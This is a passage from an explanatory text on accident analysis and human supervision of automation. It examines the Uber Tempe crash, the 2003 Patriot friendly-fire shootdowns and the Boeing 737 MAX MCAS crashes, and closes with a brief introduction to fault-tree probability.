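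Uber's alert came too late for anyone to respond. When the system sounded an alert earlier in the trip because it was disengaging, the operator took three seconds to take control. If she reacted equally fast, she would have needed a warning at least 4.1 seconds before impact, but at that point the software still classified Herzberg as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path. Because Volvo's warning was switched off, the operator could have prevented the crash only if she had already been watching the road.

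### Why supervisors stop watching

Uber's design depended on the operator intervening when the automation failed, which people do badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks are often rare and difficult, and automation removes the everyday practice that would prepare someone for them.

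Bainbridge's main examples came from industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a novice when taking over. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel.

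She also warned that the first people to supervise a new automated system can rely on skills from their years of manual work. Their successors never acquire those skills, so a system may become harder to rescue over time even if nobody changes it.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than an operator, the operator has little basis for judging when to overrule it.

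Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That limit is too strict. In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, but still caught about three-quarters of them. Monitoring at that level is still useful, although a safeguard that misses a quarter of emergencies is a poor one to rely on alone.

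In the best-known experiment on complacency, ten years after Bainbridge's paper, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while a computer monitored the engine instruments. The participants also had to catch any faults the computer missed. They caught about a third of the faults the computer missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People who had only the instruments to watch caught nearly all of them.

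The computer in this experiment missed faults far more often than a commercial system would, so we cannot infer from the results how people behave when a failure comes once in several years. The research that the NTSB reviewed suggests that people are less likely to detect failures in systems that rarely fail. People with only one task did well in the experiment, but the sessions lasted just half an hour, and bored supervisors may take up a second task, as the operator at Tempe did.

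People also vary widely in how fast they take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator in 2017 and found that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. Drivers would presumably be quicker in an emergency, but an analyst still should not put the average time into the inequality, because a design that works for the average driver may fail for many others.

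Automation often prevents more accidents than its supervisors fail to stop, and Bainbridge did not oppose it. She argued that designers should not count on a person to rescue the system unless they have made a rescue possible. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she had described remained.

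### What Uber had removed

The operator at Tempe had completed the test route 73 times with the automated system driving. That night, she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same section of road without incident.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is only part of the explanation, because Uber banned phone use while driving and her show was already streaming before the car reached a public road. But complacency may explain why breaking the rule seemed safe. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors rarely checked the videos from the camera pointed at each operator, and usually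 did so only after someone reported a possible violation.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people. Uber cut this to one after it installed a tablet that made it easier to log events, and told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars. Other companies still used two, including General Motors' Cruise, according to Fortune (2019). The second person's main job had been to follow the car's path and record events on a laptop, so they were not a full-time lookout, but their presence would have made it hard for the operator to watch television.

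Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes so the two systems could run together.

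Each decision had a technical or commercial reason, but together they left one person to make up for everything the software could not do. The self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Nobody was specifically assigned to work out what the operator would have to do once the other protections were removed.

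### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The operator at Tempe ran out of time, but the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents during the invasion of Iraq had other problems.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if a person authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, among many more aircraft, where it was easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned in 1992 about relying on this mode.

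The first shootdown, of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, had organisational, hardware and software causes. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the equipment for identifying the aircraft as friendly was faulty, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of the fault. The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, by criteria broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend.

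The organisational causes were training and equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second method, used by all the coalition's planes, of identifying friendly aircraft.

The crew had the authority to fire or hold fire, a working control and about a minute to decide. But their screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them, and they got no reply when they tried to identify it electronically. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Army, however, had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US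 Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. In the second shootdown, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

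The officer had the authority to hold fire and a control that worked, but he did not know or did not remember what it would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the crews responsible.

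The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. In Hawley's view, the order removed the Patriot from combat.

### A safeguard or someone to blame

Critics of human supervision argue that companies and armies keep a person in the loop largely to have someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The critics can cite Tempe, where the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

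American rules require "positive human control" over automated weapons, but Hawley, writing from experience, says that in practice this can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. He considers a system fully automated in effect if its crew has too little training to question it.

Defenders of human supervision can point to accidents that supervisors prevented. A strong example is the duty officers who doubted the false missile warning in June 1980. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat people's variability as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. Successful interventions are also easy to miss, because accident files mainly record failures. In one case in Uber's records, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. This counts as a crash, even though the operator may have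 prevented a worse one.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy in Iraq and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. A greater role might well have saved the F/A-18, since a launcher that waited for explicit approval would not have fired on an order to get ready. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down already made the final decision and believed their screen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after a volley of Houthi drones and missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many factors, including the stress on the crew and their equipment.

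The critics are right about many supervision arrangements, but wrong if they mean that supervision can never work. An operator can also be at fault and still have been a poor safeguard. The Tempe operator broke an important rule, and Uber should have expected some operators to break it. To separate the operator's fault from the weakness of the safeguard, an analyst can ask what other trained people would probably have done in the same seat after the same number of uneventful hours. If many would have failed too, replacing the operator will not remove the hazard.

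Supervision works best when people have minutes to decide and a source of information that does not depend on the system they are checking, as the officers did in 1980. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build the process if engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

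Supervisors also need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. She admitted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Hawley wanted crews to work through difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. He criticised the Army for relying on drills before 2003 and for moving people to other jobs before they became proficient.

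Uber's changes after the crash addressed several of the five conditions. It put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second person and the camera began to address the problem.

The simplest change was to reduce the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car takes about 6.6 seconds to cover the 243 feet from the bend to the place where Herzberg died and can stop in about 23 feet. A driver would therefore have had about 6 seconds to start braking instead of 2.8.

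## A full analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air fell into the Java Sea eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX 8, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and software that relied on it kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

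In a CAST analysis, the loss is the 346 deaths. The hazard is a tail set too far nose-down for the pilots to hold the aircraft level. The constraint is therefore that no automatic system may move the tail further than the crew can counter, and the analyst has to explain why nobody enforced it.

### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, pivots to keep a 737 in balance. Pilots adjust, or "trim", it with electric switches on the control wheel or with a hand-turned wheel beside their seats. A cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down. Two cutout switches disconnect the electric motor. Pulling the control column moves a different surface, the elevator, but a stabiliser at the wrong angle can overpower it.

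The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. During the design, Boeing found that the larger engines would probably make the controls too light at high angles of attack, according to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). Certification rules forbid controls that get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing altered the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It also made the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

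The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight-control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side.

Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation separately. If a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and started again if the measured angle of attack was still too high. Boeing assumed the pilot would have returned the stabiliser to its proper position by then. From a typical setting of 6 units, three full activations without correction would move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

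On older 737s, pulling back on the column cut off any nose-down trim, so a pilot who pulled instinctively also stopped the stabiliser. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

Each angle-of-attack sensor was also a common cause of failures, because it helped to calculate airspeed and altitude and controlled the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A false reading could therefore activate MCAS and, at the same time, set off misleading warnings about other problems.

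### The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft

The aircraft's problems began with a different sensor. In late October the captain's airspeed and altitude kept disappearing from his display, because a coil in the left angle-of-attack sensor lost its connection when it was cold. The fault was comparatively safe because the computers recognised the signal as invalid and stopped using it.

On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor with a second-hand one that Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had overhauled a year earlier. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators found that a technician at Xtra could have caused the same error in both of the sensor's outputs by leaving a switch on one instrument in the wrong position, and that the final tests would not have revealed it. Divers recovered no part of the sensor, so the switch explanation is an inference,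 but data from the flight recorder leave little doubt about the 21-degree error.

The test required the engineer in Denpasar to hold the vane in three positions and read the angle at each, but the engineer did not record the readings. The engineer later gave investigators photographs as proof of the test, but they showed another aircraft. When the US investigators and Boeing ran the test on a sensor misaligned by 33 degrees, the sensor failed it. KNKT concluded only that it could not determine whether the Denpasar test had been successful.

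A different crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening. The stick shaker started at lift-off and ran for 96 minutes. MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain decided that the stabiliser was running away and turned off its trim motor with the cutout switches, more than two minutes after declaring an urgent problem by radio. When he turned the motor back on, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and had the aircraft trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

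His entry in the maintenance log mentioned a warning light and the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. He also sent the airline a safety report saying the trim had been "running to the wrong direction". The safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

An alert might have led the engineers in Jakarta to the faulty sensor. Boeing intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. A supplier's software made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020. Without the alert, the engineers flushed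 the lines that measure air pressure, cleaned a connector, and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m.

### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew took off at 6:20 a.m. Their stick shaker also started at lift-off, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return, and the captain did not answer.

MCAS could operate only with the flaps up. The flaps were up about two minutes into the flight, and MCAS then ran for ten seconds, moving the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed the nose up and asked for the flaps to be extended again, which stopped MCAS. Two minutes later the pilots raised the flaps a second time, so neither seems to have connected the flaps with the automatic trim.

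Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain countered it each time and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was trying to find and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He started reading it three minutes and forty seconds after the captain first asked for it. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes, and neither pilot declared an emergency.

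The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little. In the last minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it nose-up for about 10. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. He was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, whereas certification rules allow 75 for a brief pull with both hands. The aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute before it hit the sea.

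### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian pilots had more information than the Lion Air crews. Aviation Safety Network records that Boeing issued a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings on 6 November 2018, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive the next day. Both instructed pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved on its own. Regulators ordered airlines to pass on the instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

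Flight 302's angle-of-attack sensors agreed during the take-off run. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right peaked at 15.3, and the captain's stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot for about half a minute and raised the flaps. When the autopilot disconnected, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The captain trimmed back only slightly before a second activation took it to 0.4.

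The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, then suggested using the cutout switches. The captain agreed, about 35 seconds after MCAS had first acted. They had diagnosed the problem correctly, and far sooner than the crew that saved the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed.

But the stabiliser was at only about 2.3 units when the crew disconnected its motor, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. As the aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum speed, the force of the air made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn, and the first officer reported that it was not working. About two and a half minutes later the stabiliser moved under electric power again, so the crew had evidently turned the motor back on. They briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS activated, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The Aircraft Accident Investigation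 Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) places the crash 28 nautical miles south-east of the airport.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed in its design documents that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. The US House transportation committee published extracts from these documents in September 2020. The documents also record a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react, and the result was "catastrophic".

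The captain of flight 610 took about eleven seconds to trim against the first MCAS activation. By KNKT's timings, he averaged 3.9 seconds over the next 21 activations, almost exactly as Boeing had assumed, but the aircraft still crashed. Boeing's assumption covered how fast a pilot reacts to one activation, but not a pilot who never finds the cause, gets tired or busy, and hands the controls to someone who has not been countering MCAS.

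Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations and decided they were no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would trim back fully each time. They did not test this assumption. In the simulator, they moved the stabiliser without simulating a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker, disagreeing airspeeds or a checklist while they reacted.

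These tests determined how closely Boeing had to examine MCAS. Manufacturers rate a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" in normal flight. Only a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to trace which single faults could activate MCAS and to calculate the probability of combinations of faults.

Boeing kept the "major" rating after it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT gives two versions of how Boeing assessed the larger movement. In one passage, pilots tried it at low speed in the simulator and rated it minor. In another, Boeing had simulated only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees and relied on engineering analysis for the rest. Neither version includes repeated activations or the other warnings, the conditions that the crews could not manage.

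### What Boeing decided, and the documents that show it

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner fitted with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered it in July 2011. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737. The MAX's main selling point to existing customers was that their pilots could switch to it after a short computer course. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

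The committee published other documents that connect this aim to MCAS:

- Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.
- In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. The design did not change.
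- In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing raised its authority in the same month.
- In 2017 Lion Air asked about simulator training for its MAX pilots, and Forkner talked the airline out of it.

The first and third of these clearly helped to cause the crashes, because a pilot who has never heard of MCAS is unlikely to work out what it is doing while the stick shaker is rattling. Competition with Airbus is less clearly a cause. It explains why Boeing wanted to avoid training, but does not obviously explain why MCAS relied on one sensor. Boeing's earlier system of the same name, built for a military tanker, compared two sensors. Doing the same on the MAX would have cost little, since both sensors were already on the aircraft. However, an alert for a disagreement between them might have required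 extra training, so competition may also have contributed to the reliance on one sensor.

There is evidence both that this was deliberate concealment and that it was normalisation of deviance. In November 2016 Forkner wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator at low speed, and that he had therefore misled regulators without knowing it. He did not correct what he had told the FAA. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency. But a jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about MCAS's expansion. If the lawyers were right, the manual writers and software designers were working from different descriptions of the same system. Both accounts could be true, because Forkner could have missed the change in March and kept quiet about it in November.

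### Certification by Boeing's own staff

By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing, including the safety assessment of MCAS. US law allows this, and it was normal practice. The agency had far fewer engineers than Boeing, and the previous 737 model, certified in a similar way, had a very good safety record.

Delegation creates a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who did this work said they perceived undue pressure. But the conflict of interest probably did less harm in this case than the way information about MCAS was scattered. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the system's larger authority, but the separate FAA group that decided on training was unaware of it and approved the short computer course and a manual that did not mention MCAS.

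Foreign regulators relied on the FAA in turn. Indonesian officials spent ten days at Boeing in April 2017 validating the FAA's certificate for the MAX. Boeing described MCAS to them, but they ran short of time and asked for more time to discuss Indonesia's own requirements.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that more MAX aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change because it expected the emergency directive to protect passengers until then. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months later.

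### The control structure

The analyst can now set out what each controller should have prevented, what it did and why. (For the software, the last column gives its designers' reasoning.)

| Controller | The constraint it should have enforced | What it did | Why that seemed reasonable at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS software | Move the stabiliser nose-down only when the aircraft is really near a stall, and never further than the column can counter | Acted on one false reading, and started again five seconds after each correction | Boeing had rated an unwanted activation "major" and expected pilots to restore the trim fully |
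| Pilots | Keep the aircraft in trim, and disconnect the motor if it moves the stabiliser on its own | Flight 610: countered MCAS 21 times but never used the cutout switches. Flight 302: used them, but with the stabiliser still far nose-down and the thrust high | Flight 610's manual did not mention MCAS, and the warnings pointed to airspeed. Flight 302's crew followed the central step of the new instructions |
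| Airlines and their engineers | Fly only aircraft whose faults they have found and repaired, with crews who are ready for likely failures | Lion Air's contractor fitted a misaligned sensor and released the aircraft after an incomplete log entry. Ethiopian Airlines passed on Boeing's instructions | The original fault had gone, and the aircraft had just landed safely. Boeing and the FAA had not asked for simulator training |
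| Boeing | Ensure that no single fault can lead to a loss of control, and tell pilots and regulators how the aircraft behaves | Used one sensor, quadrupled the authority, tested MCAS without the other warnings and left it out of the manual | Engineers treated MCAS as a small extension of a familiar system, and the FAA's guidance supported their assumptions about pilots |
| FAA | Check independently that the safety assessment matches the final design, and ground an aircraft with an uncontrolled hazard | Delegated the assessment, approved minimal training, and let the MAX fly after the first crash | Delegation had worked before, and the agency thought its directive would be enough until Boeing corrected the software |

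Pilots, maintenance engineers and the regulator all lacked feedback they needed. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack. The maintenance engineers had no alert showing that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and the flight crew's report to them did not mention the stick shaker. The FAA's training group was working from an outdated description of MCAS, which Boeing's engineers had since changed.

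We can judge how much each cause in the table contributed by asking what would have happened without it. If its sensor had been correctly aligned, flight 610 would almost certainly have arrived safely, but the Ethiopian aircraft would still have crashed, because its sensor had never been through Xtra's workshop. If the captain of the previous flight had written a full log entry, the engineers might have grounded the aircraft, but that too would have saved only flight 610. If MCAS had compared both sensors, it would not have activated on either flight. The single-sensor design was therefore the most important cause, though not the only one worth correcting.

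### Where the investigators disagree

Four official bodies commented on the crashes, and they differ mainly over the pilots and the Ethiopian sensor.

KNKT named the widest range of causes, listing nine contributing factors. The first was that Boeing's assumptions about pilots, though consistent with industry guidelines, were wrong. Others were the sensor repair, the log entry, and the crew's handling of the warnings. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), KNKT concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events but that other factors were also necessary.

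KNKT criticises the first officer in detail. His training records contained repeated remarks about aircraft handling and situational awareness, and Lion Air's briefings in response did not help. The criticism is fair as an account of the last minute of the flight. But Lion Air had rated him qualified, and Boeing had designed the aircraft for pilots whom airlines rate as qualified.

EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident bureau, gave a narrower probable cause, namely repeated MCAS inputs from a false reading. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the report as blaming Boeing alone.

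The United States and France, which had both taken part in the Ethiopian investigation, objected to its report. The US investigators published their comments separately because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out (NTSB, 2022). They agreed that MCAS had caused the dive, but held that the pilots could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The French bureau wrote in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (BEA, 2023) that the crew should have trimmed more and reduced thrust, and that the Ethiopian report should have analysed how the two pilots worked together.

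All of these bodies had reasons to be partial. The EAIB answers to the government that owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the American investigators represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. Their claims are better judged by how well each one fits the flight data.

The American explanation of the sensor failure is more convincing. EAIB attributed the false reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, which stopped the sensor's heater. NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. The reading jumped to 74.5 degrees within about a second of looking normal, and the heater failed at almost the same moment. Losing the vane explains both, since the heater is inside it. A failed heater alone seems unlikely to swing the vane so far on a mild morning. According to the state news agency (ENA, 2022), Ethiopia's transport minister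 also said the final report had confirmed that nothing was wrong before take-off, which is hard to reconcile with an old electrical fault.

The cause of the sensor failure matters less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. A bird strike would strengthen the case against a one-sensor design, because birds hit aircraft often and a designer has to assume that one will eventually hit a sensor.

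The French and American criticism of the pilots is probably correct about what would have saved the aircraft. With less thrust, the hand wheel would have been easier to turn, and a few more seconds of electric trim before the cutout would have relieved most of the force on the column. Boeing's bulletin did mention trimming first, but only as something the crew *could* do. The NTSB calls the EAIB's finding about missing documentation misleading because airlines had received information on MCAS four months before the crash. That criticism is fair with regard to the documents, but reading a notice does not prepare pilots as well as practice does.

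The pilots were not necessarily the main cause. Of three crews that faced a false MCAS activation in service, only one recovered, and it had a third pilot in the cockpit. Three is a small sample, but more crews would probably have recovered if ordinary pilots could be relied on to react in four seconds. The US investigators complained that EAIB had missed lessons about training that other airlines could use, but they were not defending Boeing's assumptions. In September 2019 they had recommended that manufacturers test pilots' reactions with all the warnings a failure would produce.

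The three crews differed in which of the five conditions for intervening they met. All three had a signal and the authority to act. Flight 610's pilots lacked understanding, because they could not connect what they felt to a system they knew. Flight 302's pilots understood enough to use the right switches, but then lost their working controls, because the hand wheel was too heavy to turn and switching the motor back on reactivated MCAS. EAIB's investigators tested the wheel forces in a simulator and on a rig. Their word "unrecoverable" describes the final dive well, but not the minute after take-off.

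### What changed afterwards

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. Boeing had described the main software changes when the Indonesian report came out: MCAS would need both sensors to agree, would activate only once for a false reading, and would never exceed what the pilot could override with the control column.

| Cause | Change | What remains |
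|---|---|---|
| One sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, so a false stick shaker and false airspeeds are still possible |
| MCAS could repeat and overpower the column | One activation for each event, within a fixed limit | Little, if the software works as described |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert was missing from most aircraft | It works on every MAX | The alert helps engineers more than it helps pilots in the first minute |
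| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Boeing added it to the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training | Later software could be left out in the same way if nobody enforces disclosure |
| A repair shop and an engineer missed a misaligned sensor | The FAA closed Xtra's repair station and had airlines test the sensors before the MAX returned | Future repairs still depend on people doing the tests |
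| Boeing tested failures without their side effects | A law of December 2020 tightened the rules for safety assessments and for assumptions about pilots | The rules depend on inspectors who can recognise a bad assumption |
| Boeing's staff certified its design under pressure | The same law gave the FAA a say in who does this work and penalties for managers who interfere | The FAA still delegates |

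The software changes deal with the hazard directly and would have prevented both crashes. The organisational changes are harder to judge. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that should have held it. The accident did not involve MCAS, but it suggests that Boeing's problems went beyond one piece of software. The FAA limited production of the MAX afterwards. In September 2025 the agency again allowed Boeing to issue some of the final airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019.

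### The legal outcome

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training group. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance and paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. In May 2024, after the Alaska Airlines accident, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor.

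The department then abandoned the prosecution. Under a May 2025 agreement, Boeing was to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families, and to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest. Some families challenged his decision in the court of appeals.

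Boeing has settled most of the civil claims. It accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, so juries decide only how much it owes. In November 2025, the first jury to reach a verdict awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million in 2022 for misleading investors about the aircraft's safety. Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes.

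## Putting numbers on combined causes

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", so it never had to calculate how likely several faults were to combine. Engineers call this calculation probabilistic risk analysis and usually do it with a fault tree.

### Fault trees

The analyst starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works down through whatever could produce it. The tree stops at basic events, such as a broken wire, for which somebody may have a failure record. Two kinds of gate connect the events. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent events with probabilities p and q:

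AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small

Suppose a pump stops if its motor fails (probability 0.01) or its power supply fails (0.02). The OR gate gives a probability of 0.0298 that the pump stops. If a second pump has its own motor and supply, the probability of losing both pumps should be 0.0298², or about 0.0009. If the two pumps share one supply, the probability is about 0.02, more than twenty times higher, because a supply failure alone stops both.

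A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that produces the top event, but would not if any one of them were missing. The pumps with a shared supply have two such sets, one containing only the failure of the supply and the other containing the failures of both motors. *Causal Analysis*, another chapter of Johnson's handbook on incident reporting, describes a way of analysing accidents that treats an event as a root cause if it belongs to every minimal cut set.

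Multiplying the separate probabilities of A and B failing at an AND gate is a shortcut. The probability that both fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. The shortcut works only if A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails. Bad management breaks this condition, as a shared power supply does, but unlike the power supply it usually doesn't appear on the drawing.

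### Three safeguards in a badly run company

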